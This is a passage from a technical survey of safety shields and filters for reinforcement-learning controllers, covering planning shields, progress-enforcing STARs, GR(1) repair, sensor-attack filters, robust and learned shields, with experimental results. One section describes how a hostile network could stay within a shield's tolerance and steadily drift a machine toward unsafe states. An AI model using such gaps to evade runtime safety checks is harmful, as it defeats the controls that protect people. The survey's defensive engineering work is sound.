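### Shields that plan the replacement

The backup policy in model predictive shielding is meant to recover safety, though it can itself be learned, as Bastani explained in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues argue that such backups often hinder the task because they ignore it.

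Their version adds a local planner. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the planner looks for safe recovery actions that make short-term progress and lead to high long-term rewards. The network also learns from these recovery plans during training. On the two-lane track, a planner that looked five steps ahead could find a way round the crate.

The planner can only do this if it has the crate's location. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that shields of this family need a representation of the safe states to plan with. When an obstacle appears, someone or something has to update that representation before the shield can plan around it, as with relabelling.

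Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested a planning shield on exactly this kind of change. Their policy isn't a neural network but a table of Q-values, the expected total reward for each action in each state. Dyna-Q, the learning algorithm, builds the table from real experience and from extra practice in a model of the environment. The shield uses the same model after training:

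1. It checks whether the policy's next action, and the N actions after it, would all be safe. If so, the robot takes the proposed action.
2. If not, the shield copies the Q-values of nearby states.
3. It practises in the model with safety enforced, so that an attempt to enter a blocked cell leads to the fallback action instead, and updates the copy.
4. It picks the action with the highest value in the updated copy, checks that it is safe, and executes it.

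Whether the robot gets past the crate depends on the prediction horizon, N. In cell 2 of lane 0, practice shows that proposing "forward" now leaves the robot where it is, so "switch lane" is the best choice. In lane 1, with N = 0, the shield checks only one action ahead. Returning to lane 0 is safe, so the shield allows it and the loop continues. With N = 1, the shield also checks the action after that, which is "forward" into the crate. This triggers more practice, which shows that returning is now a poor choice, so the robot goes forward in lane 1.

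Jin and colleagues used grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells. They trained the policy in one layout and tested it in another without further training. In one test, a new row of four blocked cells cut across the path the policy had learned. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The results are averages over several starting cells, with the length of the route given as a multiple of the shortest possible one:

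| Method | New row of obstacles | Gate closed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no shield | collides | collides |
| Policy retrained in the new layout | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Planning shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
| Planning shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Planning shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

The row of obstacles had the same effect as the crate. The stopping shield kept the robot safe and stationary, and with N = 0 the robot was still looping after 30 steps. With one more step of lookahead, it reached the goal by a route about 6 percent longer than the shortest.

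The simple stopping shield did best at the gate, because waiting was the best choice. The retrained policy had learned a detour and took it even though the gate was about to open. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the detour would be better, but the stopping shield would still make the robot wait. The planning shield can revise its choice at every step. It updates only the temporary copy of the Q-values, so when the gate opens, the robot returns to the route it learned in training.

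The extra length comes partly from random actions that the shield takes deliberately. A horizon that is too short can trap the robot in a loop, so the shield sometimes picks an action at random and checks it for safety like any other. Planning also slows each step. In the test with the row of obstacles, a step took 1.6 times as long with N = 1 as with the retrained policy, and 2.5 times as long with N = 2. These figures exclude the time spent on retraining, which is large.

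Jin and colleagues assume that the designer supplies both a model of the environment and a controller known to be safe. They argue that, with suitable settings, the shield finds the best safe route if the model is complete, the obstacles stand still and the horizon covers every state the robot can reach. But with that horizon, the shield solves the whole task again on the updated map, as a synthesis algorithm does after relabelling. A shorter horizon requires less computation, but the shield then relies on Q-values that predate the obstacle for everything beyond the horizon.

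Moving obstacles soon leave little free space in such plans. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that gives hard guarantees must treat all these cells as blocked.

### Shields that enforce progress

A planning shield searches for a good detour, but a designer may also want a guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. A list of allowed actions can't guarantee this, because the robot may keep switching between them without reaching the goal, as in the example of the robot in front of the pillar.

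Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, deal with this by adding rules about how often the robot may or must take an action. Their shield covers ω-regular requirements, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes both avoiding unsafe states and eventually reaching a goal. An algorithm solves a game on the graph of states and actions and produces a template with three kinds of rule:

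- The robot must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only a limited number of times.
- If it keeps returning to states where the actions of a *live group* are available, it must keep taking one of them.

In cell 2 of lane 1, "forward" can form a live group. The robot may return to lane 0 a few times, but not for ever. To enforce this, the shield counts how often the robot has passed up the chance to go forward, and it increases the weight of that action accordingly:

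weight of a live action = the policy's probability for it + g × missed chances

The enforcement parameter g sets how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield gives unsafe actions a weight of zero and lowers the weight of a co-live action each time the robot takes it. The count of these uses returns to zero when the robot takes an action from the live group. After adjusting the weights, the shield rescales them to add up to 1 and drops any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold.

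Suppose the policy returns to lane 0 with 90 percent probability and goes forward with 10 percent probability, and g is 0.5. After one missed chance, the weight of "forward" is 0.6 out of a total of 1.5, so its probability is 40 percent. After two it is 55 percent, and after ten it is 85 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the shield drops the return to lane 0 after 34 missed chances, and the robot has to go forward.

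The shield takes over gradually, and the user can change g while the robot is running. This partly answers the objection that a shield enforcing arrival might take over too early. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a robot with a nearly empty battery needs a strong push towards its charging station, while one with plenty of charge can be left to its task.

The shielded robot provably meets the requirement if it starts in a state from which this is possible. The guarantee covers every run or holds with probability 1, depending on how the designer models chance events. It doesn't include a deadline, so a robot with a small g may take a very long time to arrive. The shield requires information about which states can follow each action, but not about their probabilities or the rewards used in training.

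Their software lets a user draw new walls and goals on a grid while the robot is moving, and it recomputes the shield each time. The main experiment tested how the shield trades reward for progress on 383 random grids between 5 and 13 cells wide. The policies had trained to collect rewards, and the shield also made them visit a target area repeatedly over 100,000 steps.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues added random actions to the same policies, which makes a robot wander into the target area sooner or later. At a similar average reward, the shielded robots visited the target area much more often. Adding more random actions never raised visits above a very low level. A higher g led to more visits and less reward, especially when the target area was far from the rewards. The researchers didn't compare STARs with the closest existing shields because they had no access to the tools for them.

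The shield was also applied to a simulated lunar lander. The original policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad, and the shield added the requirement to land there.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A weaker kind of shield blocks actions that would make the goal unreachable but doesn't push the robot towards it. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a specification of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide. The specification's format, GR(1), can express both safety rules and goals that the system must reach repeatedly.

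Their shield would stop a robot from entering a one-way street that leads away from its goal, but it would not get the robot past the crate. In cell 2 of lane 0, the goal remains reachable however long the robot waits, so the shield always allows waiting. Georgescu and colleagues say that the shield keeps such goals achievable but that these goals are "strictly not enforced".

The method adds a way to repair the specification when the environment breaks an assumption. When a monitor detects a violation, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can't, the learning program weakens some of those too, and the synthesis tool computes a new shield.

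On the two-lane track, the specification might assume that cell 3 of lane 0 is always free. Because the crate makes this false, the program would remove the assumption, and the tool would find that the goal is still reachable through lane 1. If crates blocked both lanes, the system would have to give up the goal, and it would record that decision in a form an operator could read.

Georgescu and colleagues didn't test the method on new obstacles, but their experiment with the submarine game *Seaquest* shows how a repair can give up a goal to preserve safety. In training, the submarine used one unit of oxygen per time step. In the test, it started using two per step once its supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The shield was supposed to keep the submarine from running out of oxygen and keep divers at every depth within reach. It couldn't do both at the higher rate, so the repair dropped the goals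 for two depths and kept the oxygen rule.

Shields based on the old consumption rate failed in at least 99 percent of test episodes. With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 points on average. A shield designed in advance for the faster rate scored 76, but each shield had only five training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Two learning algorithms that limit violations without a shield also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but scored only 20 and 22. The published success rate of 100 percent for the repaired shield measures only compliance with the oxygen rule, not how many divers the submarine reached.

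Pausing the agent while the repair runs is harmless in a video game, but a moving vehicle would need a safe way to stop or wait. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs can become slow when the specification is large or changes often.

### How much is left for the network

An ordinary shield for a delivery drone can leave the destination out of its model. If the shield also has to get the drone there, its model must include the goal, the obstacles and the possible movements, which is everything a synthesis algorithm needs to compute a controller.

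According to Anand and colleagues, computing their templates also has the same worst-case complexity as computing an ordinary winning strategy for the game. An ordinary winning strategy is already a controller that reaches the goal. On the two-lane track, where the robot only has to arrive, an engineer with such a model could have the robot follow the computed route without the network.

The network is still useful when some ways of doing the task are better than others and the specification doesn't distinguish between them. Georgescu and colleagues measured this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump has to run when the water is high but must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but in the test they did. The repair changed the first rule to require pumping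 only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The researchers compared a controller synthesised from the repaired rules with a learned policy behind the adaptive shield. The reward was negative because it counted the costs of electricity, of switching the pump and of high water:

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Obeyed the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised from the original rules | −821 | never |
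| Synthesised from the repaired rules | −1,018 | always |
| Network, no shield | −672 | never |
| Network, fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | never |
| Network, adaptive shield | −765 | always |

The shielded network and the synthesised controller both always obeyed the rules, but the network's costs were about 25 percent lower. The electricity price varied, and the network could pump early when power was cheap, whereas the synthesised controller ran the pump only when the rules required it.

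A synthesis method that took the price of electricity into account might have closed some of the gap, just as a different method might have in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The gap was also smaller in the training environment, where high water and methane never coincided. There, the shielded network's costs were only about 2.5 percent lower than those of the controller synthesised from the repaired rules.

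## When the model behind the guarantee is wrong

The proofs behind shields and synthesised controllers assume that the dynamics model includes everything the machine might do and that the controller receives the machine's true state. If either assumption is false, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the real machine.

### What a shield withstands

A shield checks each proposed action against the model and the measured state, so safety doesn't depend on how well the network is trained or whether an attacker controls it. In the braking example, the car will still stop before the obstacle even if an attacker makes its network propose full acceleration at every step. The attacker can keep the car from reaching its destination, though, because most shields don't enforce progress.

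Some designs that need less computation give up part of this protection. Verification-guided shielding switches the shield off where a verifier has proved the original network safe, but those proofs do not apply to a network with altered weights. Aegis allows an action if it is close enough to the fallback program's action. A tampered network could stay just within that threshold and steadily push the machine towards the edge of the safe region. A shield that limits only the risk of each decision has a similar weakness, since a hostile network can take the largest permitted risk every time.

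Faults in the sensors or the brakes are more dangerous, because the shield relies on both. The car weighs 1,000 kg, travels at 10 m/s and needs 10 metres to stop with its full braking force of 5,000 newtons. Suppose the network holds that speed, and the shield starts full braking when the measured distance to the obstacle falls to 10 metres. Single faults then have these effects:

| Fault | True distance when braking starts | Speed at impact |
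|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | the car stops just in time |
| Measured distance is 2 m too long | 8 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Readings arrive 0.3 s late | 7 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Brakes have half their force | 10 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Sensor misses the obstacle | the car never brakes | 10 m/s |

With half the braking force, 2,500 newtons, the stopping distance doubles from 10 to 20 metres. If an obstacle is 15 metres ahead, the old shield calculates a margin of 5 metres and lets the car drive on, but the true margin is −5 metres. Even if the car braked at once, it would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s.

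The shield also cannot detect the fault until the car brakes. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the speed should be 9.5 m/s but is 9.75 m/s. A monitor could detect the difference, but by then the car is only 9 metres from the obstacle, so a brake test before the trip would be more useful.

A synthesised controller that brakes at the same point has the same accidents. It has no network for an attacker to corrupt, but someone could alter its stored table of actions, and without a shield nothing would check the altered actions.

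Model errors can break the controller's guarantee of arrival as well as its guarantee of safety. In the corridor example, the controller takes a long step from anywhere between 7 and 7.5 metres, because such steps are at most 2.4 metres long in the model. On a polished floor, a step of 2.6 metres could carry the robot from 7.45 to 10.05 metres, into the wall. If worn wheels shorten every long step to one metre instead, the robot stays safe but may need more than the guaranteed six steps. A shield built from the same model would also permit the step into the wall, though a network that tended to choose short steps might never propose it.

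### Updating the shield or the policy

Stolz and colleagues tested how much of the system needs to change when the vehicle's physical properties change. They trained the policy on a simulated vehicle with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied the maximum forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and compared four responses: changing nothing, updating only the shield, updating the shield and fine-tuning the policy, and updating the shield and retraining the policy from scratch.

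The old shield failed mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high, and updating it eliminated all collisions. The update needed no training, only new values for the mass and the two forces.

The updated shield intervened more often when the vehicle had weaker brakes. Stronger brakes allowed the policy more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. More powerful acceleration slightly reduced performance, but fine-tuning or retraining in that setting improved both reward and the share of episodes that reached the goal. In most other settings, extra training made little difference. Fine-tuning took 200,000 steps, a tenth of the original training.

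In this experiment, safety depended on updating the shield, and retraining the policy could at most recover performance. Stolz and colleagues attribute the small benefit of retraining partly to the vehicle's simplicity and expect larger effects in more complex systems.

One proposal is to link the shield to the engineers' other models, so that a change to the brake specification automatically changes the shield. This works when someone enters a redesign into those models, but the models don't update automatically as the brakes wear.

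The alternative is to design the shield for the worst brakes the car might have. A shield designed for 2,500 newtons keeps the car safe with either braking force. But with an obstacle 15 metres ahead, it limits the car to 8.7 m/s, whereas a shield designed for 5,000 newtons allows 12.2 m/s. Designing for a quarter of the original force would halve the permitted speed. Stolz and colleagues therefore argue that error margins suit small uncertainties but can't cover large changes.

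### False and ambiguous readings

A shield can also include a margin for errors in sensing. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) covers machines that use a neural network to estimate their state. Small changes to the network's input, from noise or an attacker, can shift the estimate a long way. At each step, a verification tool calculates bounds on the estimates that such changes could produce. A filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then adjusts the action to be safe for every estimate within those bounds. The guarantee is absolute for changes up to the assumed size, but doesn't cover larger ones.

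An attacker may also take over a sensor and make it report anything. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) protects a drone against this by considering every state that is plausible given the readings. Suppose a vehicle has three distance sensors and an attacker controls at most one. If they report 15, 15 and 30 metres, the obstacle must be 15 metres away, because a true distance of 30 would require two false readings. If there are only two sensors and they report 15 and 30 metres, either could be correct, so the filter has to allow for the obstacle being 15 metres away.

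Uncompromised sensors have errors too, so the filter surrounds each plausible state with a ball of nearby states and applies a barrier condition that covers all of them. This guarantee is also absolute under its assumptions, which include a known limit on the noise, but it makes the vehicle unnecessarily cautious. In the two-sensor case, an attacker could report an obstacle 3 metres ahead on an empty road, and the vehicle would have to stop.

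Accurate sensors can also fail to distinguish between some states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) track the set of states the machine might be in. After each action, an algorithm works out which states the machine could have reached from those in the set, then removes any that don't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

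Suppose the cart near the wall is moving at speed 2 and its sensor can't distinguish cell 6 from cell 7. It could safely hold its speed in cell 6 but has to brake in cell 7, so the shield makes it brake in both.

The shield has to be computed for sets of states, because there may be no action that is safe in every state of a set, even if each state has a safe action. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the environment into parts, compute a shield for each part, and allow only actions that every part's shield allows. In a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computation time from 105 minutes to 25. With 401 states, the undivided computation exceeded the limit of about 28 hours, while the divided one took 27 minutes.

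In the experiments, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield committed none. After training, 95 percent of shielded runs succeeded, compared with 40 percent of unshielded ones, partly because the shields also blocked dead ends. During training, the success rate was 75 percent with the divided shields and 90 percent with the undivided one.

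The guarantee is absolute if the model contains every transition that can happen. The shield doesn't need their probabilities. But if a slippery floor can carry the agent two cells and the model allows only one, the true state may drop out of the set of states the shield tracks, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Ranges instead of estimates

When a shield permits a small risk, it relies on probabilities that engineers usually have to estimate from trials. If a cart's brakes failed in 10 out of 100 trials, the estimated failure rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 17.6 percent. At x = 8 and speed 2, the crash risk could then be as high as 32 percent, compared with the 19 percent calculated earlier. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, that upper limit falls to 23 percent.

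*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such ranges. As in the interval models described earlier, it assumes that an adversary picks the worst value each time. The shield starts with a risk budget for the whole run. With each action, the policy also outputs how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts the action and the division only if the average of the shares, weighted by the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no more than the current budget.

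This division avoids the conflict in the earlier two-corridor example because the policy assigns its risk to the corridors before the robot enters one. The researchers prove that, for the model with ranges, every policy the shield accepts is safe and every safe policy has a division that the shield accepts. An ordinary trained network doesn't output a division, so an engineer would have to add one. In the experiments, a heuristic chose the division.

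Data alone can't rule out an outcome that has never occurred. A hundred trials without a brake failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3.6 percent. The method therefore needs either a list of the possible outcomes or a known lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the video game *Pac-Man*. They sampled each combination of state and action between 10 and 20,000 times. With small or moderate samples, shields built from simple estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met the requirement but earned less when data were scarce. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the smallest samples left ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the samples grew, rewards approached those of a shield built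 from the true probabilities.

The guarantee is probabilistic in two ways, because it permits a limited risk and depends on ranges that contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. The safety test covered only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence than the test. The guarantee also covers only the system that was sampled, so it no longer applies if the brakes wear out later.

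### Predicting with a margin of error

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the dynamics of machines with continuous states, using Gaussian processes while the policy trains. Their shield makes the same check as the fallback shields described earlier, except that it predicts regions instead of single states. The regions are larger where data are scarce, and the last one must lie inside the invariant of a linear backup controller.

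The shield calculates these regions with formulas. Testing an action by random simulation instead would take about 46,000 runs to establish with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and the shield would have to repeat the test at every step.

The guarantee is probabilistic and holds for any network. If each check fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 percent. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, disturbances within known limits, approximately Gaussian predictions, and Gaussian processes whose error estimates are not too low. The designers must also supply the backup controller and its invariant, so they need to know something about the machine beforehand.

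Early in training, the predictions were still inaccurate and some violations occurred. At the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in all ten tasks. A comparison with PPO-Lagrangian, a learning algorithm that adjusts a penalty for violations but has no shield, shows what this safety cost:

| Task | Reward with the shield | Reward of PPO-Lagrangian | Safety rate of PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
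| Cart that balances a pole at a set speed | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Car on a hill, with a wall behind it | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Navigation, second obstacle layout | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Navigation, fourth obstacle layout | 15.5 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.9 | 0% |

In the fourth obstacle layout, the shielded agent earned less than half the reward of the unshielded one, which got its higher reward by always breaking the safety rule. On the road, keeping to the speed limit did not reduce the reward. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian isn't quite even, since it had no backup controller.

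In the hardest test, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables had to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller's verified invariant, which was too small, and describe finding larger invariants for such robots as an open problem.

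### Learning the model from accidents

Engineers sometimes have neither a model nor a backup controller. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield from the agent's own experience. An algorithm arranges the recorded sequences of actions and outcomes in a tree, then merges points from which the same actions had the same results. The merged tree is a small automaton, and solving the safety game on it gives a shield. The algorithm rebuilds the shield regularly as training continues.

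Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried in the current situation, if that action caused an accident in a situation that looks equivalent. Early in training, two situations may look equivalent only because the agent has seen little of either. The algorithm therefore merges them only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and outcomes. It also permits actions it has no information about, because otherwise the agent could never explore.

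The guarantee becomes absolute once the automaton reproduces all the system's behaviour, which requires enough exploration and a system without hidden randomness. Until then, the evidence for safety is only empirical. In all seven simulated tasks, each repeated 30 times, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour. The reduction was 77 percent in a car-racing game but only 20 percent, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623, in a grid world with another moving robot. Thousands of collisions would destroy a real robot, though they may be acceptable in a simulator.

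The effect on performance varied. In the racing game, the trained controller's average reward rose from 376 to 622. In the grid world, it fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and the share of safe test episodes fell from 80 to 73 percent. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked useful exploration because it treated harmless situations as equivalent to dangerous ones. Training time also increased, in the grid world from 3 minutes to 76.

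### Safety filters for camera images

Some failures are hard to describe even with a good list of state variables. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets shouldn't spill them, but an engineer would struggle to write equations for the bag and its contents. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states are failures.

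Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the latent states from which failure is unavoidable and trains a separate safety policy to avoid them. At runtime, the filter predicts the result of the main policy's action and switches to the safety policy if the result is too close to those states.

The researchers checked the method against a known answer using a simulated car that had to steer round one obstacle. They tested 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid it. The image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of them, and a policy trained with the exact state and dynamics did so from 246. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 percent of all states as safe.

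In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a block from between two others without knocking them over. In 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 18 (36 percent) to 10 (20 percent), and all other runs succeeded. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the difference. A competing filter with a strict risk threshold still failed in 22 percent of runs and left the task unfinished in another 70 percent.

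Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of sweets. An imitation policy trained to be unreliable often spilled about 85 percent of the contents. With the filter, all but one of the runs with any spill lost less than 5 percent. The filter didn't interfere with a more careful policy.

This safety is empirical. The learned solution to the reachability problem is approximate, and even a perfect one would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When the researchers trained the car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The missing data made the filter too cautious here, but missing data can also make it miss a danger. If the training images contain no spills from a certain kind of bag, the classifier may label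 such a spill as safe.
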